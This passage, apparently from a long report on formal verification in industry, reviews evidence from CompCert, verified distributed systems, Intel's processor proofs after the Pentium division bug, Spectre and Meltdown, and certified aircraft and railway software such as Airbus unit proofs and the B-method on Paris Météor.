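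The most instructive errors were in CompCert's Rocq specification. When CompCert expands one instruction into several, the extra ones may overwrite registers, and the specification must list which. On three processor families, the lists were incomplete. This caused no wrong code, because CompCert never kept anything important in the unlisted registers, so random testing couldn't have revealed the errors. But an engineer could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, completed its proof, and released a compiler that broke programs.

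The paper concludes that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The location of the bugs is stronger evidence than their number, because GCC and LLVM have far more users to report bugs and far more features where bugs can occur.

### CompCert in industry

Airbus has used CompCert to reduce the worst-case execution time of some of its software by 12%, according to Bernardi and colleagues, who take the figure from a set of slides. Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given processor, and it matters in flight control because each calculation must finish before the next one is due. Makers of flight-control software have traditionally switched off most compiler optimisations because they could not trust them. If Airbus measured against such code, the 12% reflects the benefit of having an optimiser it can trust, and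 we can't infer from it how CompCert compares with GCC at full optimisation.

The engine maker MTU has used CompCert to compile the control software for emergency generators in nuclear power stations. Anyone can download the compiler's source code, but the public licence covers only uses such as research, teaching and evaluation. The German company AbsInt sells the commercial releases. For some processors, it also sells Valex, a tool that checks the work of the unverified assembler and linker by comparing CompCert's assembly code with the finished binary.

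### Three distributed systems

The verified distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied show the same pattern, since none of the 16 bugs was in a protocol. Their method was less random than Csmith's. They read the code and documentation for assumptions that might be false, and wrote tests for them. They also built a tool that disturbed the network and disk by duplicating and reordering packets, cutting writes short and returning spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

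Of the 11 bugs in the layer between verified code and the operating system, five involved communication, three involved the disk, and three involved limits on resources such as memory. Nine could make a server crash or hang. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose or duplicate packets, but their algorithm was designed for a reliable network. A duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an older one, so that a user saw a reply without the original message. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as they modeled it. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in this layer.

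For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. All four had protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to prevent a real problem, but these made up only 12 of the 555 bugs, or about 2%. Another 230 were in single-machine data storage and 160 in management tools. If these systems are typical, verifying the protocol alone would leave nearly all the known bugs in place. The researchers warn against comparing totals directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

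### Testing the verification tools

The tools that check proofs are programs too, and some have failed badly. IronFleet's distribution included a copy of the solver Z3 with incompatible libraries, which made Z3 crash at once. The tool that managed the verification read the first message in the output, which reported no errors, and ignored the next, which reported the crash, so it accepted any program, even one containing a false assertion. Neither fault was in the proof-checking logic.

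According to Donaldson, Csmith also led to the discovery of fifty bugs in Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) reports that Frama-C in turn detected undefined behaviour in programs generated by development versions of Csmith, although those programs compiled and ran without trouble.

Several groups, including Donaldson's, have also used random testing to find bugs in Dafny, both in its verifier and in the compiler that turns verified programs into runnable ones. Donaldson considers compiler bugs especially insidious because the compiled program is wrong even though its source has passed human review and proof. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists faults that a random tester called AValAnCHE found in another program verifier, VerCors. AValAnCHE's inputs are grammatically valid but don't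 resemble useful programs, so it's hard to say how often users would encounter these faults.

Donaldson and his colleagues also tested commercial equivalence checkers, which hardware companies use to show that a circuit design computes the same results as a model written in a C-like language. Some companies rely on these tools when they approve a design for manufacture. The group's tester, Equifuzz, generates a complicated model that is equivalent, by construction, to a trivial circuit. Suppose the model always produces 5, but the checker reports that the model produces 7 and so differs from a circuit that produces 5. The checker has failed to prove something true, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. Equifuzz then runs the checker again to see if it will prove that the model always produces 7. If the checker succeeds, it has proved something false. Equifuzz found several bugs of each kind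 in major commercial tools, and the vendors have since fixed them.

Even so, Donaldson is not fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice. Rocq's history gives this view some support. Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit one by accident, fail to notice, and so prove a false theorem about an optimisation that still passes ordinary tests. Their argument assumes that the proof's author isn't trying to cheat. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of the tools matters more when the programmer is an adversary.

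### Errors that random testing cannot find

The CompCert results apply only to the kinds of programs that Csmith can generate. The 2011 version generated no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so six years of processor time did not test how CompCert handles them. The choice of generator also strongly affects how many bugs testing finds. In a week of testing the same compilers, Csmith found 86 distinct crashes, while four older generators found between 9 and 33.

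Counting how many lines of a compiler the tests execute doesn't help much either. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own tests raised the share of GCC's lines executed only from 75.13% to 75.58%, yet Csmith found many bugs that GCC's tests had missed. Many of these bugs were probably in lines that GCC's tests had already executed, but with values that didn't trigger them.

Some errors escape because the test programs and the specification omit the same behaviour. In CompCert's model of C, a request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, a verified optimisation could therefore delete the code that handles a failed request, and the theorem would still hold. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does this. They noticed the problem by studying the model. Csmith could not have exposed it because the programs it generates never make such requests.

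Comparing compilers doesn't reveal a misreading of the standard that everyone shares. The 1999 C standard doesn't explicitly make it undefined to divide the smallest integer by −1 and take the remainder, but most compilers treat it that way. Csmith does too and excludes the operation from its test programs, so comparing compilers on those programs won't show whether that reading is wrong.

Testers can also test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly damages a verified program, for instance by deleting statements, and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may not require whatever the damaged code did. They used the tool to automate the discovery of IronFleet's missing rule about duplicate requests, which took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on which function was damaged. The tool can only reveal requirements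 that the programmers implemented but left out of the specification, so it misses any requirement that nobody thought of.

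## Processor design after the Pentium division bug

In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers when dividing. Intel's testing had missed the fault, which cost the company $475 million. Intel then began proving its processors correct, although no regulator had ordered it to. Within about fifteen years, formal verification had replaced most of the testing of one large part of a processor.

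### The fault

The Pentium's method of division resembles long division on paper, except that it works in base 4 and the digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Edelman (1996) describes this method, called SRT division, for a numerator *p* and a divisor *d* that are at least 1 and less than 2. The first remainder, *p*₀, is *p* itself. Each step chooses a digit *q*ₖ and computes the next remainder:

*p*ₖ₊₁ = 4(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ*d*)

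The quotient is *q*₀ + *q*₁/4 + *q*₂/16 and so on. To divide 1 by 1.5, the processor can start with the digit 1, which leaves 4(1 − 1.5) = −2. Choosing −1 next gives 4(−2 + 1.5) = −2 again, so every later digit can also be −1, and the quotient is 1 − 1/4 − 1/16 − … = 2/3.

Each digit must keep the next remainder between −8*d*/3 and 8*d*/3. The factor is 8/3 because the largest number these digits can represent is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + … = 8/3. If the remainder goes beyond these limits, no later digits can give the right answer. Often either of two digits would keep it within them, so the processor can choose a digit without computing the remainder exactly. It uses the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor to look up a digit in a table.

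Five cells of the Pentium's table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. Suppose *d* is 1.5, which makes the limit 4, and the remainder has reached 3.9. The digit 2 gives a new remainder of 4(3.9 − 3) = 3.6, which is within the limit. The digit 0 gives 15.6, which exceeds the limit, so the rest of the quotient is wrong.

The mathematician Thomas Nicely reported the first errors, which were small. Tim Coe, a chip designer at another company, built a software model of the divider that explained the known errors, and found much larger ones. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, Coe (1994) described dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727. This should give back 4,195,835, but his Pentium gave 4,195,579, 256 too low. The correct quotient is 1.3338204, so the Pentium's must have been about 1.3337391.

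Random testing was unlikely to find the fault. Earlham College's course page *Pentium FDIV bug* puts the chance of an error at 1 in 9 billion, so a billion random divisions would have about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance would require about 27 billion. One of Coe's correspondents ran about 25 billion divisions on a finished chip, but before a chip exists, engineers can test only a simulation of it. Intel's simulation of a complete Core i7, a much later and more complex processor, ran at two or three clock cycles a second. At three cycles a second, 27 billion cycles would take 285 years, and one division takes many cycles. Simulating a single unit is faster, and companies run many simulations at once, but testing by simulation still falls far short of 27 billion divisions.

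A tester who knew which divisors to try could have done much better. Coe and Tang (1995), in *It takes six ones to reach a flaw*, proved that a division can fail only if six particular bits of the divisor are all 1, which is true of one divisor in 64. One such divisor is 3,145,727, which in binary is 10 followed by twenty 1s.

Intel said that a faulty script had left five entries out of the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuitry, instead finds 16 missing entries, only five of which cause errors, and attributes them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Comparing the chip with the intended table would have exposed a script error, but if the intended table was itself wrong, the chip would have matched it, and only a proof about division could have found the mistake.

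Intel at first replaced processors only for customers it thought needed a replacement. After weeks of criticism, it announced on 20 December 1994 that it would exchange the processor for any concerned owner (Intel, 1994). Its results for that quarter included a charge of $475 million, or $0.70 a share, for replacements and other costs. Net income after the charge was $372 million, down from $594 million a year earlier. McLellan (2019), in *Formally Verifying Processor Security*, a blog post for the design-tool company Cadence, summarises Intel management's response as "don't ever let this happen again" and dates Intel's first proofs about the Pentium's floating-point unit to 1996.

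### Checking a circuit for every input

Chip designers rewrite the same circuit several times, each time in more detail or to make it smaller or faster. Equivalence checking proves that two versions compute the same results. An adder makes a convenient example because it works like addition on paper. Each column takes one bit from each number, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It produces a sum bit and a new carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1:

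carry = (*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (*b* and *c*)

The circuit for the sum bit already computes "*a* xor *b*", which is 1 when *a* and *b* differ. An engineer could save space by reusing it:

carry = (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and (*a* xor *b*))

If *a* and *b* are equal, both formulas give *a*. If they differ, both give *c*. These two cases cover all eight inputs, so the formulas are equivalent. An adder for 64-bit numbers has 129 input bits, counting the first carry, and about 7 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test. But the proof can go through the adder column by column, because if both versions receive the same carry into a column, they pass the same carry to the next one. The proof for the whole adder is therefore only 64 times as long as the proof for one column.

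Tools automate this in two main ways. The first uses a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests the input bits in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. The diagram for the carry tests *a* and then *b*, gives the answer at once if they are equal, and otherwise tests *c*. For a given order, each function has exactly one such diagram, so the tool builds a diagram for each formula and compares them. Testing an adder's bits column by column keeps the diagram small, but testing all the bits of one number before the other makes its size grow exponentially with the width of the numbers. For multiplication, the size grows exponentially whatever the order.

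A SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. To compare two circuits, the tool gives the solver the formula "the two outputs differ". If no values satisfy it, the circuits are equivalent. If the engineer had written "(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*)" by mistake, the solver would return *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 1, where the carry should be 1 but the faulty circuit gives 0.

Intel uses equivalence checking to show that its circuit schematics match its register-transfer level code, which describes how data moves between registers in each clock cycle. The result depends on the checker, and Donaldson's group found commercial checkers that proved false statements. Equivalence checking also doesn't show that the code itself is right, so Intel's engineers compare the code with a specification, mainly using a method called symbolic trajectory evaluation.

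Ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and works out the values on the others. Symbolic simulation puts variables on the input wires, so the other wires carry formulas, which Intel's tool stores as decision diagrams. One run of a three-input adder with the symbols *a*, *b* and *c* therefore replaces eight ordinary runs. Symbolic trajectory evaluation adds the value X, meaning "unknown". An "and" gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, while one with inputs 1 and X outputs X. Engineers can put X on any wire they expect not to matter, which keeps the formulas small. A property that holds with X on a wire also holds with 0 or 1 there, so a bad guess can make a proof fail but can't make a false property pass.

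The natural specification of floating-point division is that the result equals the true quotient, a real number, correctly rounded. This is hard to state in terms of bits alone, but proof assistants can express it directly. At Intel, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify algorithms for division, square roots and functions such as sine. At AMD, engineers and outside researchers used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify the division algorithm of the K5 processor and later the floating-point circuits of the Athlon. ACL2 specifications can also run as programs. *Microcode Verification*, a paper on another company's processor, describes an ACL2 model that executes about 250,000 of the processor's internal operations a second, so engineers can test the model they use in proofs.

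### The Core i7 execution engine

Intel extended its use of formal verification over several generations of processor. On the Pentium Pro, it was essentially a one-off research project on floating-point circuits. On the Pentium 4, it became part of product development. On the Core 2, it covered almost all the circuits that compute results in the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out calculations. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that formal verification became the main way of checking this cluster before manufacture for the Core i7.

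The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations that a processor breaks its instructions into. For each one, the team specified the result and proved that the circuit produced it. Most proofs needed only direct symbolic simulation. Multiplication and division were too large for this, so the team split those proofs into stages. The division proof has to show that the remainder stays within its limit at every step, a condition the Pentium violated.

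The proofs of individual operations assumed that the surrounding control logic worked correctly. To justify that assumption, the team proved an invariant with about 800 parts. It was long partly because the processor stops the clocks of idle circuits to save power, so the engineers couldn't assume that a signal would move through the cluster on schedule. They also turned their assumptions about the rest of the processor into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip. These checks exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict.

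The work took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at a time, about the same as a normal testing team for such a cluster or slightly more. The team still used simulation for early basic checks and moderate stress testing, but it dropped the usual large campaign of random tests meant to cover every interesting case. Kaivola and colleagues describe the five bugs that the proofs missed, but do not say how many the proofs found.

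| Fault | Where it appeared | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong signal when a negative infinity passed directly to a floating-point store | First chips | The specification left this case open |
| One of two values lost when both of a core's threads sent an update at once | First chips | The team had not yet verified this logic |
| Wrong type of error reported for some memory loads | First chips | The agreed protocol with the memory cluster was wrong |
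| Wrong precision flag for some very small results | Simulation of the whole chip | The code and the specification both came from an older design and missed the same change |
| Reading a stored constant corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Simulation of the whole chip | The team had not yet verified this logic |

Three of the five bugs therefore came from wrong specifications and two from unfinished work. None came from an error in the tools or the method. Intel fixed the three bugs that reached the first chips before it began selling the processor. No other cluster had so few bugs in the first chips. The comparison isn't fair, because the execution cluster consists largely of self-contained units that suit symbolic simulation, and the team was reporting on its own project. Still, it is close to the one Jones asked for, because it compares formal verification with serious testing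 at the same company and on the same product.

The paper also explains why formal verification often looks like a poor investment. If a company adds it to a full testing programme, the tests find most of the bugs first. A small formal effort then finds nothing new, and a thorough one finds only a few more bugs at high cost. Proving part of a design doesn't save much testing either, because random tests aimed at that part also happen to exercise the rest. The savings come when proof replaces most of the testing of a whole cluster, which Intel could attempt only after years of developing tools and experience.

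### Adoption and first-silicon success

Intel's practice is not typical of the chip industry. The main source on adoption is a survey that Wilson Research Group runs for Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools and so has an interest in the results. Siemens' *Part 11*, on the 2012 survey, estimated that about 32% of projects used formal property checking or automatic formal checks. In property checking, engineers write their own statements about a design and prove them, while automatic checks look for standard problems such as deadlock. According to SemiWiki's *The state of IC and ASIC functional verification*, a later round found property checking in 35% of designs and automatic checks in 32%. Adoption is considerably higher for designs with more than 10 million logic gates. Three decades after the Pentium bug, most projects therefore still seem to do without property checking.

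The same survey measures first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chips need no redesign before production. Siemens's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports a rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rate was between 30% and 33% for most of the 2010s, according to *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, a paper from Siemens's training site, Verification Academy.

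The long-term fall may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that participants came from industry lists until 2024, when a sample provider began recruiting them, and warns against comparing exact figures from before and after the change. But Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 participants also came from industry lists, so the date of the change is unclear. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is easier to interpret because Siemens says it used the same method both times. In 2026, 320 of the 604 participants worked on chips of the relevant kind, and an unusually large number worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are difficult to get right.

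These figures are weak evidence of whether formal verification works, because they don't compare projects that use it with projects that don't. First-silicon success is also a demanding measure. The Core i7 would have failed it, since even its best-verified cluster needed three fixes. A chip may need a redesign because of its power supply, clocks or firmware, and Harry Foster, Siemens's chief verification scientist, thinks no single cause explains the decline. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that more failures now arise from interactions between hardware and software. Such failures can occur even when each part satisfies all its formal properties.

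### Meltdown and Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that let a program read data it is not allowed to access. Both exploit speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which way a program will branch and continues instead of waiting to find out. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back.

A Spectre attack can exploit a program that checks whether a position lies inside a list, reads the number at that position, and uses the number to choose which of 256 rows of a table to read. The attacker first supplies many valid positions, so that the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a position outside the list, where a secret number, say 83, is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the 83 and fetches row 83 of the table. It discards the results when the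 check fails, but row 83 remains in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker then times a read of each row, finds that row 83 is the fastest, and learns the secret. Meltdown uses the same timing method, but it reads the operating system's memory directly. Affected processors did reject the forbidden read, but only after later instructions had used the value.

The registers and memory hold correct values throughout both attacks. A processor's manual doesn't restrict what remains in the cache, so a vulnerable processor could still be proved to compute what the manual requires. Intel's model of the Core i7 execution cluster left out memory and caches. To exclude these attacks, a specification would have to require that an attacker could not use timing to distinguish two runs that differ only in the secret. Researchers had known since the 1990s that timing could reveal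 secrets, but processor makers had not required their proofs to rule this out.

Later work at Intel suggests that the missing requirement was a large part of the problem. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) adapted the company's symbolic simulation of the execution cluster to look for data leaks. They found potential leaks that nobody had known about, even though engineers had been verifying this cluster thoroughly for about two decades. The tools could therefore find such leaks once somebody specified what to look for. The whole problem may still be hard, since Spectre involves branch prediction and caches, which lie largely outside this cluster.

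More ordinary faults still reach customers. In 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, used fuzzing to find Zenbleed, a fault in AMD's Zen 2 processors. After the processor undid a wrongly predicted instruction, part of a register could still hold another program's data. In 2024 Intel attributed crashes in two generations of its desktop processors to excessive voltage that damaged the circuits over time. A proof about the chips' logic would not have prevented this physical damage.

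### Why processors suited formal verification

A processor has a fixed number of wires and registers, and most of its operations finish within a few clock cycles, so engineers can simulate an operation symbolically from beginning to end. A software loop, by contrast, may run any number of times and use a growing amount of memory. Decision diagrams can grow exponentially even for a finite circuit, but the structure of arithmetic circuits usually lets engineers divide a proof into manageable parts.

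The cost of errors also matters, because nobody can rewire a chip that a customer has bought, whereas a software company can send out a corrected program the same day. An update to the processor's internal code can avoid some faults, but it often slows the processor. According to Kaivola and colleagues, when Intel added formal verification to testing, it chose the areas where a missed error would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra work.

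Processors also have unusually stable specifications. New Intel processors must run old programs, so most instructions keep the same meaning for decades, and two volumes of manuals describe them. Engineers can reuse a formal specification of addition or division in the next design, along with much of the proof. Kaivola and colleagues found that this made later projects considerably easier. The hardest specifications to write were for internal operations that no manual described properly. Reuse can also carry over outdated specifications. In the case of the wrong precision flag, engineers had taken both the code and its specification from an older design, so the two matched even though both were out of date.

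## Aircraft and railway software under safety certification

Intel could replace testing with proof once its own managers were convinced. A company that makes controls for aircraft or trains also has to convince a safety authority before its product can carry passengers. If the authority still requires the usual tests, a proof only adds to the cost, so the rules about what counts as evidence matter as much as the verification tools.

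### What DO-178C requires

Makers of airliner software follow DO-178C, a standard issued in late 2011. Before anyone writes code, engineers judge how serious the consequences of a software failure would be. That judgement sets the software level, which determines how many objectives the company must meet for approval.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
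| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statements, decisions and individual conditions |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major, with discomfort or injuries and more work for the crew | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Many objectives concern requirements, which come in two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough that a programmer can write code directly from them. The applicant must show, among other things, that the requirements are accurate and consistent and that the code complies with them.

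Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercise. If the tests derived from the requirements never reach a line, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the line may not belong there. For a decision such as "the landing gear is down and the speed is low", level B requires a test in which the whole condition is true and one in which it is false. Level A also requires evidence that each part can change the result on its own, which takes one test with both parts true, one with only the first part false, and one with only the second part false.

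*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) cites an estimate that aviation projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development activities. The DO-333 supplement therefore matters commercially, because it lets applicants replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The analysis can replace reviews of requirements, designs and code written in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. It can also replace many tests of code against requirements, but not the tests that show the software works on the real hardware. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues) describes how an international subgroup developed proposals for such guidance.

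### One objective, two sets of evidence

One objective is to show that the executable program complies with its low-level requirements. For example, a function that limits the commanded angle of a control surface must return inputs between −20 and 20 degrees unchanged, return 20 for anything higher, and return −20 for anything lower. The input is a 16-bit integer, so it has 65,536 possible values.

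| Question | Evidence from tests | Evidence from proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code return the right values? | Expected and actual results for selected inputs | A proof for all 65,536 inputs |
| Has the applicant checked enough? | Tests for every requirement, and structural coverage | A proof for every requirement, and a justification of every assumption |
| Are the requirements complete? | Reviews, and code that no test reached | A check that the cases cover every input and fix every output |
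| Does the code do anything extra? | Code that no test reached | An analysis of which inputs affect which outputs, and a manual review for unreachable code |
| Does the result hold for the executable program? | The tests run that program | An analysis of what the compiler did to the proved code |

Suppose the programmer types 22 instead of 20 in the check for large inputs, so the function returns 20 only when the input is above 22. Tests with −30, 0 and 30 will all pass, execute every statement and take every decision both ways, but the function will return 21 instead of 20 for an input of 21. DO-178C also calls for tests at the boundaries of a range, and a test with 21 would expose the mistake. A proof would fail because of the inputs 21 and 22, without anyone selecting them.

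The proof depends on its assumptions, so the applicant must justify them, for example by explaining why a sensor never reports more than 90 degrees. The completeness check would reveal that the requirements don't say what happens at exactly 20 degrees, but not that the limit should have depended on airspeed. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement.

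A person must look for unreachable code because DO-178C does not accept a tool that misses some of it, and no practical tool can find all of it without raising too many false alarms to be useful.

### Unit proofs at Airbus

Airbus began moving formal verification from research projects to its avionics teams in 2001, ten years before the DO-178C standard. For parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M, it replaced some unit tests, which test functions one at a time, with what it calls unit proofs. The earlier standard, DO-178B, did not cover this, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to authorise unit proof as an alternative.

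During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as conditions that must hold before and after the function runs, and lists which inputs may affect which outputs. An engineer then writes the function in C. A tool works out how data actually flows through the code, and an engineer compares the result with the design. The tool then tries to prove that the code meets the conditions, and the engineer examines whatever it reports. Airbus has built the tool into its ordinary development system, so the proofs can run again automatically after a change.

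Airbus still tests how the functions work together, partly because it writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language and partly because those tests cover timing and hardware. It also examines the compiler's output to make sure the proved properties still hold. It uses the static analyser Astrée to rule out runtime errors, but not as a replacement for tests.

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with the extra checks, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. They give no figures in hours for Airbus, and the article's authors include employees of the aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault and of AdaCore, which makes verification tools. Airbus's use of unit proof on three aircraft is stronger evidence than their account, because Airbus could have kept using the tests that the authorities already accepted.

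Dassault has experimented with proofs that the flight control software of its Falcon jets can cope with abnormal inputs. Engineers used to argue this by hand, which took about one person-month for each release. The software contains a few hundred assertions, most of which say that a number stays within some range. Two analysers now prove them, about 85% by calculating the ranges that variables can take and the rest by deductive proof. Setup takes roughly a person-month, so Dassault saves no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Substantial changes to the algorithms can require repeating some of the setup. The saving is relative to human analysis, since Dassault had never used tests for this purpose.

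### Case studies and tool qualification

In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help applicants and authorities use the new supplement. The resulting report, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation (the range-calculation technique Dassault uses) to a two-channel flight guidance system, which calculates the pitch and roll commands that keep an aircraft on its intended path. The studies illustrate the evidence each technique can supply towards the objectives of DO-178C. Cofer and Miller did not intend them as a complete certification effort, so they are a better guide to what an applicant should submit than to what a whole project would cost.

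An authority also has to decide whether to trust the tool. If a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output, the applicant must qualify it by supplying evidence that it is fit for its purpose. The requirements are strictest for tools that produce code for the aircraft, because these can introduce errors, whereas a faulty checker can only miss them. Requirements for a checker are stricter if the applicant uses its results to justify skipping other work, such as when proofs replace tests.

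Qualifying a complicated proof tool is difficult, so Wagner and Cofer investigated an alternative for NASA in which a model checker produces a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. The applicant would then need to qualify only that program. Lean's kernel plays a similar role when it checks proofs written by others. Rockwell Collins also carried out a simulated qualification of the model checker Kind 2 with the University of Iowa between 2014 and 2016, and NASA has published the documents from it.

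### The B-method and a door interlock

European railways have their own standards: EN 50126 for safety and reliability in general, EN 50128 for software, and EN 50129 for electronic signalling systems. Software receives a safety integrity level (SIL), with 4 the highest. EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and 4, though it accepts other techniques. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023.

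The best-known formal method on railways is the B-method, which dates from the late 1980s. Engineers who use it write a specification first and refine it into a program, proving each stage as they go. Consider a train controller that gives two commands. One lets the motors drive the train, and the other releases the doors so that passengers can open them. The specification, which B calls an abstract machine, has two variables, *traction* and *release*, and an invariant:

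not (*traction* and *release*)

It also has operations that change the variables. The operation for starting the motors is:

if not *release*, then set *traction* to true

A tool called Atelier B generates proof obligations, the statements the engineers have to prove. For this operation, they must show that if the invariant holds before, it also holds afterwards. If *release* is true, nothing changes. If it is false, *traction* becomes true and *release* stays false, so the invariant holds in both cases. If the engineer had left out the condition "if not *release*", the operation could start the motors with the doors released, and the obligation would be impossible to prove.

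Real trains have doors on both sides, so the next version replaces *release* with *left* and *right*. A further invariant connects the two versions: *release* is true exactly when *left* or *right* is true. Suppose the engineer now writes:

if not *left*, then set *traction* to true

If only the right-hand doors are released, this operation starts the motors, but the abstract operation does not, because *release* is true. The refinement proof therefore fails until the engineer changes the condition to "if not *left* and not *right*".

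The last version, the implementation, contains only definite instructions, which a translator turns into code in a language such as Ada. The translator, the Ada compiler and the computer belong to the trusted computing base.

This controller is dangerous even if every proof obligation is met. The doors can release while the train is coasting at 40 kilometres an hour with its motors off, and this does not violate the invariant. The specification should have included speed, but an engineer could not learn that from the proof.

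### Météor and later lines

Line 14 of the Paris Metro, known as Météor, has run without drivers since October 1998. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reports that the line's developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. After they completed the proof, nobody detected a bug during functional validation, integration validation, tests on the line or more than twenty years of operation.

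All four authors work for ClearSy, a company whose business is the B-method, so this is another case report. But the tests are better evidence than the years of service, because testers were looking for errors at a stage when programs of this size usually still have some.

Lecomte and colleagues also describe a typical project for the on-board software that applies the emergency brake when a train goes too fast. The project contains about 100,000 lines of B and another 110,000 lines of handwritten code for functions that do not affect safety. It generates 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proves 83% of them automatically, and people prove the remaining 3,900 or so interactively.

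To help the prover, the engineers added 3,000 mathematical rules. A false rule could let the tool prove a false statement, so the rules need proofs too. The tool proved 85% of them automatically, and people proved the other 450 or so by hand. The developers of Atelier B later added a framework that is used to prove and review such rules and that produces a report for the safety authority.

Larger systems leave more proof work for people. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) describes a real controller with around 500,000 lines of B, 300,000 lines of Ada and 160,000 proof obligations. If the tool proved 83% of those obligations, about 27,000 would remain. The paper describes proof as mostly automatic but still a substantial part of the development cost. It also explains how to connect newer automatic provers to Atelier B, whose own two provers date from the 1990s.

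The B method has spread widely in the railway industry. Alstom and Siemens, which together supply much of the world's metro market, both use it and reuse their B models from one metro to the next. By 2020, one Alstom product equipped more than 100 metros with 1,250 kilometres of line, about a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. The method was also used on a smaller project, the controller for platform screen doors on Stockholm's Citybanan line, which was certified to SIL 4 in 2017. A typical team has one resident expert, often with a doctorate, and software engineers who have taken an introductory course.

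Outside railways, the B-method has spread much less than its supporters expected. In the experience of Lecomte and colleagues, companies adopt formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make some process about ten times faster. Météor's customer, the Paris transport operator RATP, required them.

### Whole systems and their data

The coasting train shows why engineers also need to model what lies outside the software. Event-B, a later relative of the B-method, is designed for this. *Lessons Learned/Sharing the Experience of Developing a Metro System Case Study* (2012) describes an Event-B model as a set of variables and events, where each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen. Some events can represent the controller's actions and others the train's movements. An engineer could add the train's speed to the door model and require it to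 be zero whenever the doors are released. The engineer would then have to prove that no event breaks this rule.

ClearSy's early models of whole systems became too large for people to manage. One went through 190 iterations and five major reorganisations. The engineers now write separate models, each one or two pages long, that capture the argument for the system's safety. They used this approach for the train control system of New York's line 7 in 2012 and again in 2014, when reusing models halved the effort. By 2020 it was in use for all the new automatic metro lines in Paris.

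A proved program can still fail if it receives the wrong data. A train calculates its braking distance from the slope of the track, so an incorrect slope can give an unsafe answer. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that Météor's developers kept the program and its data in one B project, but that proving properties of larger data sets can be "a nightmare". Alstom instead used the model checker ProB to check the data. Engineers write rules in B's mathematical language, for example that every signal in an interlocking's territory must appear in that interlocking's list, and ProB reports each signal that breaks the rule.

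Checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules by hand usually took more than six months, and the data kept changing during the work. According to Lecomte and colleagues, a computer takes minutes once somebody has formalised the rules. They consider this their one clear case of a formal method being adopted for speed. Checking data this way is a much weaker use of formal methods than a refinement proof, since it covers one set of data rather than every possible input, but it doesn't require engineers to change how they write software. *Formal Data Validation with Event-B* (2012) describes its version of the technique as ill-suited to scientific calculation.

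### Safety records without a comparison

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that, since the introduction of DO-178B in 1992, nobody had attributed a fatality to software that implemented its requirements wrongly. Most software certified under that standard had been tested and reviewed rather than proved. Certified software can therefore have an excellent record without proof, so it is hard to tell how much proof contributed to Météor's clean record.

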